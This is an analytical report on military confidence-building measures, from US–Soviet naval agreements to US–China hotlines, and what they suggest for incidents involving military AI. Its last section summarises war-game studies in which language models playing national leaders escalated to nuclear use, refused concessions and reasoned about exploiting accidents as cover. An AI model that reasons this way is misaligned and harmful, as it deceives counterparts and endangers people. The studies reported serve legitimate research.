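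Détente could explain part of the fall. Richard Nixon and Brezhnev signed their first limits on nuclear missiles at the same summit, and both navies may have received orders to show restraint. If so, harassment should have returned when relations worsened. The *Harlan County* incidents suggest that it did, for a time. But in 1983, when relations were again bad, US Navy Secretary John Lehman said that when the Americans raised a pattern of harassment at the annual review, "those practices stopped". The Soviets in turn had complained about how American fighters approached their bombers, and the US Navy changed its procedures. Lehman was building a larger and more aggressive fleet and had little reason to flatter Moscow. Winkler's *Trust Began with a Lie* (2016) describes a similar case from later in 1983, when harassment broke out after a Soviet fighter shot down a South Korean airliner and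 stopped when the Americans protested.

These cases are better evidence than the yearly totals because a specific behaviour ended soon after a complaint about it, which détente can't easily explain.

Changes in naval activity are harder to rule out as an explanation. Such changes can matter a great deal. Air incidents had already fallen sharply once American reconnaissance satellites were working, according to the Hampton Roads Naval Museum (2018), and no agreement caused that drop. At sea, evidence from the first years after 1972 points against this explanation. About 150 American and Soviet warships crowded into the eastern Mediterranean during the 1973 war, and Pedrozo reports no serious incident between them. But Soviet ships practised attacks on the American carriers late that October, so the claim depends on what counts as serious.

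The average number of Soviet ships in the Atlantic fell from about 45 in 1984 to 33 a few years later, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Seen Cutting Navy's Global Reach*. If incidents fell in proportion to the number of ships, this decline alone would reduce them from 40 a year to 29. The right measure would be incidents per encounter, but none of these histories gives that figure.

Reporting probably changed as well. A captain who knows his navy will present complaints at an annual meeting has more reason to record incidents, which would make the true fall in incidents larger than the recorded one. He might also settle a minor matter by signal and never report it, which would have the opposite effect.

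Submarines offer a rough comparison with the surface fleets, which operated under the same political conditions. The encyclopedia entry *Incidents-At-Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet* notes that the agreement, at American insistence, left out encounters between submerged submarines. American and Soviet submarines continued to collide, including in 1974, and American and Russian submarines collided in 1992 and 1993, after the Cold War had ended. But submarines hide from each other, so many of their collisions are accidents that a rule against harassment would not prevent.

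The agreement probably reduced dangerous behaviour on the surface of the sea, though by how much is unknown. *Cold War at sea*, a dissertation on the confrontation, finds that direct contact between the navies changed their conduct more than ordinary diplomacy had. The agreement worked less well when the two governments disagreed about the law. In February 1988 two Soviet warships deliberately rammed two American ones in the Black Sea. The Americans were asserting a right of passage through waters that Moscow considered closed to them, and better signals could not have settled that legal dispute.

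### Notice of exercises and the scare of 1983

On land, the main concern was that an exercise might be cover for an attack. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975 asked states for 21 days' notice of manoeuvres involving more than 25,000 troops and made inviting observers optional. In September 1981, with the Solidarity movement challenging communist rule in Poland, the Soviet Union announced a huge exercise near the Polish border but left out the number of troops. The United States later called this a violation, but other governments could do little except complain.

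The Stockholm agreement of 1986 was much stricter. States had to give 42 days' notice of activities involving at least 13,000 troops or 300 tanks and to invite observers to those with more than 17,000 troops. They also had to accept a limited number of inspections each year. In August 1987 American officers inspected a Soviet exercise near Minsk, something Moscow had refused to consider for decades. The inspections showed that states were complying. It is harder to say whether they also reduced misperception, because Mikhail Gorbachev was changing Soviet policy in many other ways.

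Neither agreement would have covered NATO's Able Archer exercise of November 1983, which caused the most famous scare of the period. The exercise rehearsed the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons and took place mainly in headquarters, with too few troops in the field to reach either agreement's threshold. Relations were already very bad after the Soviet Union shot down the South Korean airliner. New American missiles were about to arrive in West Germany, and Soviet intelligence officers had standing orders to look for signs of a surprise attack. During the exercise, the Soviet military put some nuclear-capable aircraft in East Germany and Poland on higher alert.

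How close this came to war is disputed. A 1984 American intelligence estimate concluded that Soviet leaders had not seen a real danger of imminent conflict. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board disagreed in a secret 1990 review, made public in 2015, which said the United States might have unknowingly put relations "on a hair trigger". In *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), the historian Simon Miles used Eastern bloc archives to argue that Soviet officers knew they were watching an exercise and that their leaders never prepared to strike first. There is fairly strong evidence that some Soviet forces took unusual precautions but only weak evidence that the Politburo was close to ordering an attack, though its most sensitive records remain closed.

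Even on Miles's account, Able Archer shows a gap in the existing channels. The hotline was available, but to use it Moscow would have had to admit that it was worried, and Washington did not know there was anything to explain. This is the private kind of misperception that Acemoglu and Wolitzky found so damaging in their model. Advance notice might not have helped much either. Soviet intelligence already expected the exercise, which was held every year, and notice of an exercise does not reassure someone who fears it is cover for an attack.

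Leonard Perroots, who ran intelligence for the US Air Force in Europe, learned of the unusual Soviet activity and advised against raising the American alert level in response, although no agreement required such restraint. The 1990 review called his decision fortunate, if ill-informed.

### The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers

In September 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a Nuclear Risk Reduction Center in each capital, and both opened the following year. Their staff send and receive standard messages around the clock, so a notice can go out without involving a president. They don't negotiate. From 1988 the messages included at least 24 hours' warning of long-range missile launches, and from 1989 two weeks' warning of one large bomber exercise a year.

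Under New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, the two sides exchanged about 25,000 notifications through the centres between 2011 and early 2023. This shows that two hostile bureaucracies can keep up a routine for years. The number of false alarms it prevented can't be inferred from the total, because there is no record of the alarm a launch would have caused if it hadn't been correctly announced.

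Notice of a rocket launch has to reach radar operators if it is to prevent a false alarm. In January 1995, Russian radar operators detected a rocket rising off Norway that resembled an American submarine-launched missile, and President Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase was activated. The rocket was carrying scientific instruments to study the northern lights. Norway had told the Russian government about the launch weeks earlier, but the notice never reached the radar crew.

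In June 2013 Barack Obama and Vladimir Putin extended the centres' work to cyber incidents and added a telephone line between senior security officials. This is the closest precedent for the incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed on in September 2026. Its best-known use came in October 2016, when, according to American press reports, the Obama administration used it to warn Moscow against interfering in the presidential election. No serious attack on voting systems occurred on election day, but stolen emails kept appearing online, and Russia denied any role. Because the message was a warning to a suspected attacker, it is weak evidence of how the channel would work after an accident.

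### How such measures end

The Vienna Document incorporated the Stockholm rules in 1990. It commits 57 states, from North America to Central Asia, to exchange data on their armed forces each year, announce exercises and accept inspections. In February 2022 Ukraine used one of the document's procedures to ask Russia to explain the forces gathering near the border. Russia did not answer and invaded less than two weeks later.

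The data exchange broke down in stages after that. The Czech Republic suspended its obligations towards Russia in July 2022, and Ukraine announced in November that it would not send its own data, according to TASS, the Russian state news agency. In a letter dated 16 January and made public in March, Russia then refused to take part in the 2023 exchange, Ukrainska Pravda's *Russia refuses to disclose information about its armed forces to OSCE* (2023) reported. Russia argued in the letter that any data it sent would end up in Ukrainian and Czech hands, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Kremlin refuses to disclose military data to OSCE members* (2023). It also complained that Bulgaria, Poland and France had not let its inspectors visit their bases. But it said it "does not renounce" the document, Rosa Hernández (2023) noted.

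The measure did not stop a government that had decided to attack, and it ended because of a war already under way. It may have had some value as a warning, since Russia's silence in February 2022 was consistent with a build-up for an attack, but other governments already had satellite pictures of the same forces.

Narrower measures lasted longer. In March 2023, a month after Russia suspended New START, Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov said missile-test warnings would stop too. A day later he said Russia would keep sending them under the 1988 agreement (News4JAX, *Russia to keep missile test notices under Cold War-era deal*, 2023). New START has since expired, leaving the two countries with no nuclear arms control for the first time since 1972. In *Mitigating Miscalculation*, Alberque, Pomper and colleagues (2026) judge that modest launch-notification agreements have been durable and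 recommend expanding them. These agreements last because a launch notice reveals little that a satellite would not detect minutes later, whereas a list of units and their locations is much more useful to an enemy. The sender also benefits as much as the recipient if nobody mistakes a test for an attack.

### What statistics across countries can show

One rivalry can't show how well military confidence-building measures work in general. Comparing many rivalries, with and without agreements, would help, but few researchers have done this.

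The most directly relevant data come from the University of Tübingen's *Dataset on Confidence-Building Measures*, which covers 125 pairs of rival states from 1945 to 2006. Bernauer, Brugger and colleagues, who describe the dataset in its user's manual, found 303 relevant agreements and organisations and rated each from 1 to 5. A single declaration of peaceful intentions gets a 1, regular exchanges of information and the 1972 naval agreement get a 3, and a military alliance such as NATO gets a 5.

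These ratings record how effective the researchers expected each agreement to be, based on how much a state would have to give up to sign it. The manual does not report whether the agreements affected wars or crises. Its definition is also much broader than the one used here, since it includes arms control and joint weapons projects. The researchers mostly did not record when states abandoned an agreement, which they considered rare, and that omission looks more serious after 2023.

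Two related lines of research do report effects. The political scientist Andrew Owsiak studied border agreements from 1816 to 2001 and found that neighbouring states that had settled their borders were less likely to fight wars or have armed disputes. A border treaty, however, resolves the dispute itself, which a hotline does not do. Virginia Page Fortna, in *Scraps of Paper?* (2003), examined how long peace lasted after ceasefires in wars between states. After accounting for how decisively each war had ended, how destructive it had been and how strong the two sides were, she found that peace lasted longer where the agreement included demilitarised zones, peacekeepers, outside guarantees or joint commissions to handle disputes. The joint commissions resemble the navies' annual reviews, which is mildly encouraging, although Fortna studied states that had just fought a war with each other,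 unlike the United States and China.

All such studies face a selection problem, because states choose whether to sign. Suppose there are 100 pairs of rivals. Fifty are fairly calm, with a 10% chance of a crisis each year, and fifty are hostile, with a 40% chance. Fifty of the 100 pairs sign an agreement. The table gives the expected number of crises in two hypothetical scenarios.

| | Agreement does nothing, and calm pairs are keener to sign | Agreement halves the risk, and hostile pairs are keener to sign |
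|---|---|---|
| Pairs that sign | 40 calm, 10 hostile | 10 calm, 40 hostile |
| Crises among the 50 signers | 8 (16%) | 8.5 (17%) |
| Crises among the 50 others | 17 (34%) | 8 (16%) |

In the first scenario, crises appear to fall by half because of an agreement that has no effect. In the second, the agreement actually halves the number of crises, but it appears to do nothing.

The Cold War cases contain both kinds of selection. Fear pushed Washington and Moscow to sign the hotline agreement after they nearly went to war over Cuba, and the naval agreement after years of collisions. But Redden and Saunders also attribute the naval agreement to détente and to each side's reliance on spy ships that the other could harass. A Soviet interpreter privately told the Americans that his country's admirals worried about the skills of their own young captains. Moscow already wanted its captains to act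 more carefully, and might have ordered them to do so without a treaty.

Statistical controls can help account for differences that researchers can measure, such as trade or military strength. How badly two governments want to avoid a war is much harder to measure, and it affects both whether they sign confidence-building agreements and whether they fight.

### Arms spending and racing

Almost all of this evidence concerns incidents and misperception. The limited evidence on whether confidence-building measures slow an arms race gives little reason to expect that they do.

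Two states can talk regularly and follow rules at sea during an intense arms race. The Soviet Union had roughly 4,000 nuclear warheads when the hotline opened and around 40,000 in 1986, and the naval agreement did not prevent a large American shipbuilding programme in the 1980s. These measures were never meant to limit weapons, and the build-up might have been even larger without them, so it doesn't show that they failed.

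Lacy (1991), in the RAND study *Within and Beyond Naval Confidence-Building*, explains that naval confidence-building affects what fleets do and where, but has no direct effect on their size or fighting power. He divided the proposals of the time into those that were "manageable but marginal" and those that Washington would never accept. He thought the United States and the Soviet Union would reduce the threat more by negotiating large cuts in attack submarines, which is arms control rather than confidence-building.

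A confidence-building measure could even increase military spending. The Soviet Navy was the only Soviet military branch with a formal relationship with its American counterpart, and Redden and Saunders suggest that the prestige of this relationship may have helped it compete with the other branches for money. Pedrozo makes the same argument against giving China's navy its own agreement.

The Stockholm agreement is the best evidence for a link between confidence-building measures and disarmament. Its inspections began a few months before the United States and the Soviet Union signed the treaty banning their intermediate-range missiles, and about three years before the treaty limiting tanks and artillery in Europe. Both treaties relied on much more intrusive inspections, which Soviet officers may have found easier to accept after letting Americans watch an exercise. But Gorbachev wanted to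 cut military spending anyway, and he would probably have had to accept inspectors to get the treaties even without the Stockholm agreement.

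## The record of US–China measures at sea and in the air

American ships and aircraft patrol close to China's coast, and Chinese forces go out to meet them. The two militaries have had at least one agreement for managing these encounters since 1998. The record of these agreements is the closest real test of what the two countries could achieve on military AI, because they involve the same armed forces and many of the same disputes.

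### What the agreements ask of each side

The oldest measure is the *Agreement on Establishing a Consultation Mechanism to Strengthen Military Maritime Safety* (1998), usually called the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, or MMCA. It provides for a yearly meeting, normally lasting two or three days, with an admiral or general leading each delegation. Either side can keep a subject off the agenda, and a special meeting after an incident takes place only if both want it. The agreement suggests discussing how ships should communicate when they meet, but it contains no rules for ships or aircraft. It is therefore much more limited than the US–Soviet naval agreement of 1972, which set specific rules for the two sides to review at annual meetings.

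The defence hotline, officially the Defense Telephone Link, dates from 2008. A later annex, which the U.S. Department of Defense published, explains how to use it. The caller normally gives 48 hours' notice but can skip this in a crisis. The other side should reply in writing within 24 hours, "positively or negatively", so it can refuse the call without breaking the procedure. If both agree to talk, they should preferably do so within 48 hours of the request. A reply that took the full 24 hours would come too late for the runaway patrol vessel imagined earlier, which was three hours from a Chinese-held reef.

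Two memoranda followed in November 2014. Xi Jinping had suggested such measures to Barack Obama the year before, according to *When Eagle Meets Dragon*, on Andrew Erickson's website. The National Interest's *MOUs* recounts that a Chinese fighter's dangerous pass at an American patrol plane in August 2014 gave Washington a reason to hurry. Beijing had long resisted an agreement on encounters because it seemed to cast China as a new Soviet Union, according to an article on the U.S. Indo-Pacific Command website.

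The original annexes to the *Memorandum of Understanding on Notification of Major Military Activities* (2014) cover only briefings on new policy documents and invitations to watch exercises, although the title suggests advance warning of exercises. Both are voluntary, but a host that invites observers should do so at least eight weeks ahead. Neither side may reveal a notification to others without the sender's written consent, so it is hard for outsiders to tell whether the notices reduce misperceptions, which is the premise of both 2014 memoranda, according to CSIS's *In Confidence*.

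The second memorandum, *Rules of Behavior for Safety of Air and Maritime Encounters* (2014), mostly repeats international collision regulations and a naval signalling code that both countries had already accepted. A 2015 supplement added rules for aircraft. Crews should keep a safe distance, communicate clearly and avoid "uncivil language or unfriendly physical gestures", according to The Himalayan Times' *China, US stress good manners in avoiding aerial incidents*. The Philippine journalist Ellen Tordesillas noted that the supplement leaves pilots to judge what distance is safe.

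| Agreement | What it asks for | What it leaves optional |
|---|---|---|
| Consultative agreement, 1998 | A yearly meeting, and written notice from a side that cannot take part | The agenda, special meetings and any rules of conduct |
| Hotline, 2008, with later annex | A written reply within 24 hours | Taking the call |
| Notification memorandum, 2014 | A yearly review of the notices exchanged | Every briefing and invitation |
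| Rules of behaviour, 2014 and 2015 | Safe conduct at sea and in the air | Compliance, since the rules are not legally binding |

### The collision of 2001

On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter and a US Navy EP-3 surveillance plane collided about 110 kilometres from the Chinese island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot, Wang Wei, died. The damaged American plane landed on Hainan without permission, and China held its 24 crew members for 11 days. Washington said the EP-3 was flying straight when the faster fighter hit it, while Beijing said the EP-3 had swerved.

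The consultative agreement, by then three years old, had not stopped Chinese fighters from flying very close to American aircraft, which Washington had protested about in December 2000. It also did little after the collision. American officials struggled for hours to reach anyone in authority on the Chinese side, and diplomats eventually settled the matter with a letter in which Washington said it was "very sorry" for the pilot's death and for the unauthorised landing.

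Communication ought to help with accidents like this one, since neither pilot is likely to have wanted a collision. A quicker telephone call might have saved time on the first day of the crisis, but it probably wouldn't have shortened the other ten days by much, because each government needed the other to be at fault. China had lost a pilot and had long objected to the flights, and the United States wanted its crew back without conceding that the flights were wrong.

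The Pentagon then reviewed its contacts with the Chinese military and cautiously resumed them, according to the Congressional Research Service (2005). Maritime safety talks were among the first to resume. The two sides held a special meeting in Guam that September to discuss how to avoid another such collision, and held their regular annual meeting in Shanghai in April 2002, according to the Pentagon press release *U.S., China Conclude Annual Maritime Safety Consultations* (2002).

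### The contacts China cancelled in 2022

After Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in August 2022, Beijing cancelled military talks between regional commanders, talks between defence policy officials, and the maritime talks held under the 1998 agreement. The policy talks did not resume until January 2024, and the maritime talks not until that April.

The Pentagon concludes in *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025) that China treats military contacts as "a tool to punish or reward" American behaviour. That fairly describes China's conduct in 2022, but Washington has done the same. It suspended military contacts after the Tiananmen crackdown in 1989, as the Congressional Research Service notes, and cut them back after the 2001 collision.

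The hotline was of little use, even though Beijing did not cancel it along with the other contacts. By October 2023, Admiral John Aquilino, the American commander in the Pacific, had been asking to speak to his Chinese counterparts for two and a half years without success, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. His requests therefore began going unanswered more than a year before Pelosi's trip.

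Some calls did get through in those years. Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told the Senate in 2021 that he had called his Chinese counterpart in October 2020 and January 2021 because intelligence suggested that China feared an American attack. He assured the Chinese general that none was coming. This is the best known American attempt to correct a dangerous Chinese misperception by telephone. No attack or alert followed, but it is unclear how worried Chinese leaders were or whether they believed him.

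### The balloon

In late January 2023 a large Chinese balloon drifted into American airspace and crossed much of the country. China said it was a civilian weather craft blown off course, while the United States said it was for surveillance. An American fighter shot it down off South Carolina on 4 February. The same day Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to China's defence minister, Wei Fenghe. China declined the call and later said that by using force the United States had failed to create a proper atmosphere for talks.

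The hotline annex allowed for a call to go unanswered, and a written refusal within a day would have satisfied its terms. Accounts of the episode nonetheless usually focus on the unanswered call.

The balloon is also the nearest precedent for an AI system that strays towards a rival's territory. It had no crew, and its route alarmed the US government, which could not tell whether anyone had intended it. American officials later told reporters that the wind might have pushed it off its planned route, although they still considered it a spy balloon. Beijing's account may therefore have been partly true, but Washington had little reason to believe it at the time.

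China would have been much more convincing if it had notified the United States before the balloon became public, rather than explaining afterwards. But doing so would also have drawn American attention to a surveillance programme that Beijing wanted to hide. A navy whose secret underwater drone went astray would face the same choice, and might prefer to say nothing and hope nobody noticed.

### How many intercepts, and how risky

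In October 2023 the Pentagon published its main count of risky Chinese behaviour in the air. According to CNN (2023), Ely Ratner, then the Pentagon's senior official for the Indo-Pacific, said American aircraft had been involved in more than 180 "coercive and risky" incidents since autumn 2021. That was more than in the previous decade, so the yearly rate had risen at least fivefold. Including incidents involving allied aircraft, the total was nearly 300.

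The Pentagon has since described a fall without giving a number. In late 2024 it said that China had reduced such intercepts of American aircraft since late 2023, compared with the previous two years. The Pentagon's 2025 report, published that December, also said that the "highly elevated" numbers of 2021 to 2023 appeared to have lessened in 2024. The latest official assessment therefore describes events that are now about two years old.

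It is therefore impossible to say whether intercepts fell by a fifth or by nine-tenths. In its undated online tracker, *China's air and maritime coercion*, the Australian think tank ASPI also notes the decline and says it will add unsafe intercepts of American aircraft if they resume.

A modest change in how analysts label incidents could also change the count a good deal. The Pentagon keeps its criteria for a "risky" intercept secret, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Officials did not call most of the 180 incidents "unsafe", a label they reserve for the worst cases, according to a report carried by the American broadcaster TEGNA.

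### Talks, orders or reporting

The order of events makes it doubtful that the military talks caused the fall in intercepts, although contacts resumed at about the same time. Intercepts began rising in autumn 2021, about ten months before Beijing cancelled the talks, and the rules of behaviour were in force throughout. The fall began in late 2023. Joe Biden and Xi agreed that November to restore military contacts, but the officers who deal with safety at sea and in the air did not meet until April 2024, too late for their discussions to have started the decline.

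Orders from the top explain more of the evidence. Ratner described the intercepts as a "centralized and concerted campaign" to make the United States change its operations. If he was right, whoever ordered the campaign could also end it, and a summit with Biden would have been a natural time to do so.

China's treatment of American allies supports this explanation. A Chinese fighter released flares in the path of an Australian naval helicopter in May 2024, and Chinese aircraft made unsafe manoeuvres near a Dutch one a month later. In February 2025 another fighter dropped flares within 90 feet of an Australian patrol plane over the South China Sea, The Washington Times (2025) reported. Better training or clearer rules would presumably have made Chinese pilots more careful around Australians as well, while orders to leave the Americans alone might not have.

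Intercepts of American planes fell while Chinese military flights near Taiwan increased. Taiwan detected about 2,771 Chinese military aircraft in its air defence zone in 2024, up from about 1,703 in 2023, according to the Pentagon's 2025 report. But the published intercept figures are not adjusted for how often American planes flew near China, so fewer American patrols could account for part of the fall.

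The effect of publicity is harder to separate from that of the summit. The Pentagon released photographs and videos of the intercepts in October 2023, a month before Biden met Xi. Beijing may have stopped the intercepts partly out of embarrassment, or it may have stopped them to prepare for the meeting.

The decline is probably real, though changed reporting may explain part of it. Both the Biden and Trump administrations had a reason to report good news, because each was promoting better relations when it described the decline. The preface to the 2025 report calls those relations "stronger than they have been in many years". But the same report accuses China of reckless flying near allied aircraft and of preparing for a war over Taiwan, so it does not avoid criticizing Beijing. The most likely cause is a political decision, and talks may have helped to maintain the decline by giving each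 side a way to raise complaints.

Events in late 2024 suggest that careful flying does not depend on good contact between senior leaders. That November, China refused a meeting with Austin and ignored a call request from the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. The annual maritime safety meeting still went ahead that month, and the Pentagon did not report a new surge of intercepts.

### The meetings of 2026

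Contacts were unusually frequent in 2026. Officers met in Hawaii on 28 and 29 May to review how both sides had followed the rules of behaviour since their 2025 meeting and to discuss further safety measures, according to Global Times' *Chinese, US militaries hold candid, constructive exchanges on air and maritime safety* (2026).

At a conference in Canada that ended on 2 September, Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commands American forces in the Pacific, met General Yang Zhibin of China's Eastern Theater Command for the first time. Yang's command is responsible for operations around Taiwan, so he is one of the most useful people for Paparo to know. Hai (2026), in *Taiwan region must understand signals from the China-US theater commanders’ meeting*, called the meeting a step from "restoring contact" towards "establishing mechanisms". Paparo had spoken by video to the head of the Southern Theater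 Command two years earlier.

Xi publicly supported the contacts at the White House on 24 September, saying, "Our two militaries should maintain regular dialogue" (The News International, *Xi urges US-China military dialogue and warns against confrontation*, 2026). If orders from the top matter as much as the intercept record suggests, his statement may have more effect than additional rules, as long as he maintains that position. The visit also produced the promise of a memorandum on crisis communication.

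The two militaries' working group on crisis communication then met in Washington on 2 and 3 November, for only the fourth time since October 2020. Maritime officers met again in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November, the week of the Shenzhen summit, and chose topics for 2027, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). The Chinese accounts of the Hawaii and Shanghai meetings do not mention AI or uncrewed vessels.

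### Safer patrols or fewer patrols

The United States wants these meetings to make encounters between the two militaries safer, while China wants fewer encounters. The American military described the November 2025 round in Honolulu as a way to reduce "the risk of unsafe and unprofessional encounters" (Heraldez 2025). After the Hawaii talks in May 2026, the Chinese navy said it opposed "close-in reconnaissance and harassment" aimed at China.

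This disagreement predates the rules. In 2014 General Fan Changlong, a vice-chairman of China's Central Military Commission, told the United States to halt its close surveillance by air and sea. The head of the US Navy replied in effect that the flights would continue. The negotiators avoided the dispute by making the rules "without prejudice" to either side's position on military activity in China's exclusive economic zone. In *The US-China MOU on Air and Maritime Encounters* (The Diplomat, 2014), Mark Valencia called this the agreement's most glaring loophole. He pointed out that Chinese crews often intercept American forces on purpose to send a message, so rules for unplanned encounters would not stop them.

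In June 2023 a Chinese destroyer cut across the bow of an American one in the Taiwan Strait. Asked about such incidents the next day, China's defence minister, Li Shangfu, said that the best way to prevent them was for foreign warships and aircraft to stay away.

Chinese analysts also argue that safety rules can encourage risk-taking. They compare such rules to a seat belt for a speeding driver, who goes faster because a crash seems less dangerous. On this view, the chance of a collision is one of the few things that might make Washington reconsider a patrol, so rules that reduce that chance help the patrolling side.

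Rules that make encounters safer could in principle lead to more collisions by encouraging more patrols, but only if patrols increased a lot. For example, if 1,000 encounters a year each carried a one-in-a-thousand risk of collision, there would be one collision a year on average. If rules halved that risk, the United States would have to more than double its patrols before collisions became more common than they were without the rules. Nothing in the record suggests such a sharp response. The United States resumed surveillance flights near China within weeks of the 2001 collision, and it kept flying them during China's campaign of risky intercepts from 2021 to 2023. This suggests that the number of patrols doesn't depend much on the danger, so making encounters safer is unlikely to increase it much.

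Even if making patrols safer never led to more flights, Beijing can still reject the rules because accepting them would help make the patrols routine. An American might reply that the rules also benefit China, since a collision could start a war that neither side wants. In *A Good Beginning, But Only Halfway Done*, Zhou (2015) argued that the rules also help China by putting its weaker military on a more equal footing with the American one.

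### Which lessons apply to AI

The United States and China could make rules for uncrewed vessels quickly by adding an annex to their existing memoranda, which allow new annexes by mutual consent. The two sides finished the annex on aircraft in ten months, although the Congressional Research Service had warned that disputes over American reconnaissance flights could delay it.

An annex would first have to settle what counts as a ship. The law of the sea, on which the memorandum relies, defines a warship as having a commanding officer and a crew under military discipline, and lawyers disagree about whether a vessel with nobody aboard can qualify. The question came up in December 2016, when a Chinese navy ship picked up an American underwater drone near the Philippines while the crew of the survey ship that had launched it was close by and asking for it back. China said it had removed an unidentified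 object to protect shipping, and returned the drone five days later. Seizing a crewed vessel would have been far more serious, and so less likely. Wider use of uncrewed vessels may therefore lead to more seizures, though it may also reduce deaths.

Engineers would also need more exact rules than pilots do. An experienced pilot can interpret "keep a safe distance", but engineers have to program a specific distance into a navigation system. If the two navies don't agree on one, each will choose its own, and a vessel built to keep 500 metres away may look aggressive to a captain who expects two kilometres.

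The hotline's history is the best guide to what an AI incident channel should avoid. If a procedure allows either side to refuse contact, one will sometimes refuse, most likely during a crisis. The incident notice described earlier avoids this problem because it requires no reply.

The intercepts of 2021 to 2023 are weak evidence about how the two sides would handle a navigation fault in an AI system. The rules failed to prevent those intercepts because Chinese leaders apparently wanted them to happen, whereas nobody wants a navigation fault. The 2001 collision and the balloon are closer comparisons. They are discouraging because both governments were slow to accept an innocent explanation, even when there may have been one.

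The apparent success of late 2023 would also be hard to repeat with military AI. Beijing can order pilots to fly more carefully and see results within days, but an order can't fix a software flaw that programmers don't know about, such as one that makes a drone boat misread a frigate's turn. To prevent accidents of that kind, the two militaries need the routine exchanges between specialists that contributed least to the improvement in the air.

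Aircraft crews can also film a dangerous intercept, and the Pentagon used such footage to pressure Beijing. There is no comparable footage of software that recommends targets or interprets radar signals, so yearly reviews like the maritime ones would reveal little about it.

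## Experiments, war games, surveys and a reported near miss

In an experiment or a war game, researchers can run the same crisis many times and change one thing about it. They can't do this with a real crisis, such as rerunning the 2001 collision off Hainan with a better hotline to see whether the crew gets home sooner. Researchers have mostly tested whether AI makes a rival easier to misread. They have much less often varied what the two sides can tell each other, which they would need to do to learn whether a confidence-building measure helps.

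### How people react to machines in a crisis

The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, ran an early war game on autonomous systems, set in East Asia. In *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues found that the speed of these systems led to escalation no player had intended. This makes the danger plausible, but a single game with no comparison can't show how likely such escalation is or whether crewed ships and aircraft would have led to less of it.

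The players also switched their systems between more and less autonomous settings to show resolve. A commander who lets a fleet fire on its own warns the rival that nobody may be able to stop it. That threat works only if the rival can tell which setting is on. The markings that CNAS discussed as a way to reduce doubt could therefore also make such threats easier to convey.

For *Wargame of Drones* (2022), the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg had security professionals play a crisis in which some teams lost a crewed aircraft to enemy fire and others lost a drone. The teams that lost a drone responded with more restraint. A clash between two uncrewed vessels might likewise be fairly easy to contain. The finding offers less reassurance about a drone boat ramming a crewed frigate, because the frigate's government would be responding to injuries among its sailors.

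Jacquelyn Schneider, who wrote crisis scenarios for the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, tested a related fear with Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer in a war game with 580 players, reported in *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023). Some teams had a cyber weapon that could reach the other side's nuclear command network, and some learned that their own network was vulnerable. Fear about their own vulnerability gave players no immediate reason to use nuclear weapons first, but it made them more inclined to delegate or automate the decision to launch. Teams that were confident in their cyber weapons were the greater danger because they planned more aggressive attacks on the rival's nuclear forces.

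The game was about cyber weapons, but if the result also holds for AI, it limits what openness can achieve. Exchanging information can correct a government's fear of its rival's software, but can do little about its overconfidence in its own. The rival may know that an attack on its network would fail, but it could prove this only by revealing how it protects the network.

### Language models in the place of leaders

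Since 2024, researchers have also had language models, the AI behind chatbots, play the leaders. Rivera and colleagues (2024) had models run invented nations. According to a summary in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), most models escalated, some built up arms against each other, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared models' responses to a fictional US–China crisis with those of 214 national-security experts. The models agreed with the experts on much but could be more aggressive, and their answers shifted when the scenario changed. Developers have long since replaced the models in both studies.

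Kenneth Payne of King's College London ran a more detailed simulation with newer models, described in *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne 2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 nuclear crises, 18 against each other and three against copies of themselves. On each turn, both players announced an intended action and then privately chose one, which could differ from the announcement. Their options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

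At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. The list of available actions included eight concessions, but no model chose any of them, even when losing. After a player threatened or used nuclear weapons, its opponent became less aggressive only 25% of the time. GPT-5.2 lost every game against another model without a deadline but won 75% of those with one, because the deadline made it far more willing to escalate.

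The models' handling of accidents is the most relevant result for an incident channel. The program occasionally replaced a player's choice with a more aggressive one. It told only that player about the accident and showed the opponent only the action. Accidents happened in 86% of the games, and some players' reasoning included ways to exploit them. Gemini's plan, for example, was to use its new reputation for recklessness to hold on to territory. Claude's reasoning was that an accident its rival had mistaken for a deliberate act might provide cover for a real nuclear threat. GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war twice, both times because an accident had turned a lesser choice into a full strike.

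If governments reasoned this way, a faster communication line would not help much, since a side that had just frightened its rival by mistake might prefer to leave it frightened. But some of the models' aggression came from the game's rules and instructions, which gave them an incentive that a navy with a broken patrol boat would not have. The game rewarded territorial gains, and some players were told that their opportunity might not come again. Claude cited that warning when it explained why it had to press its advantage.

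Payne also argues that trust can speed up a conflict. Two copies of Claude, each treating the other's threats as credible, reached nuclear use by the fourth turn. But two copies of GPT-5.2 treated each other as just as credible, and neither went beyond nuclear signalling, such as alerts and demonstrations, in 40 turns. Each pairing played only one game, so the difference between the models is at least as good an explanation for the faster escalation as trust.

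A more persuasive result is that GPT-5.2 did not benefit from its restraint in the games without a deadline. Its opponents came to predict its restraint and took territory, consistent with the prisoner's dilemma.

Jensen and colleagues, from CSIS and the AI company Scale AI, used multiple-choice questions instead of an interactive game, which let them run a much larger test. They asked eight American and Chinese models 9,514 questions about nuclear policy, five times each, and shuffled the answer options every time. On questions about crises, the models recommended a nuclear threat or strike in 8% to 23% of answers, depending on the model. Nearly all of these were threats, and every model recommended actual nuclear use less than 2% of the time.

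Averaged across the models, the rate of nuclear threats and strikes was 31% when North Korea was making the decision and 10% when the United States was. Some of this gap may reflect real differences in doctrine rather than bias. The models were also inconsistent. They gave the same answer on all five attempts at a crisis question only 43% of the time, and for 24% of the questions a model recommended a nuclear option on some attempts and a non-nuclear one on others.

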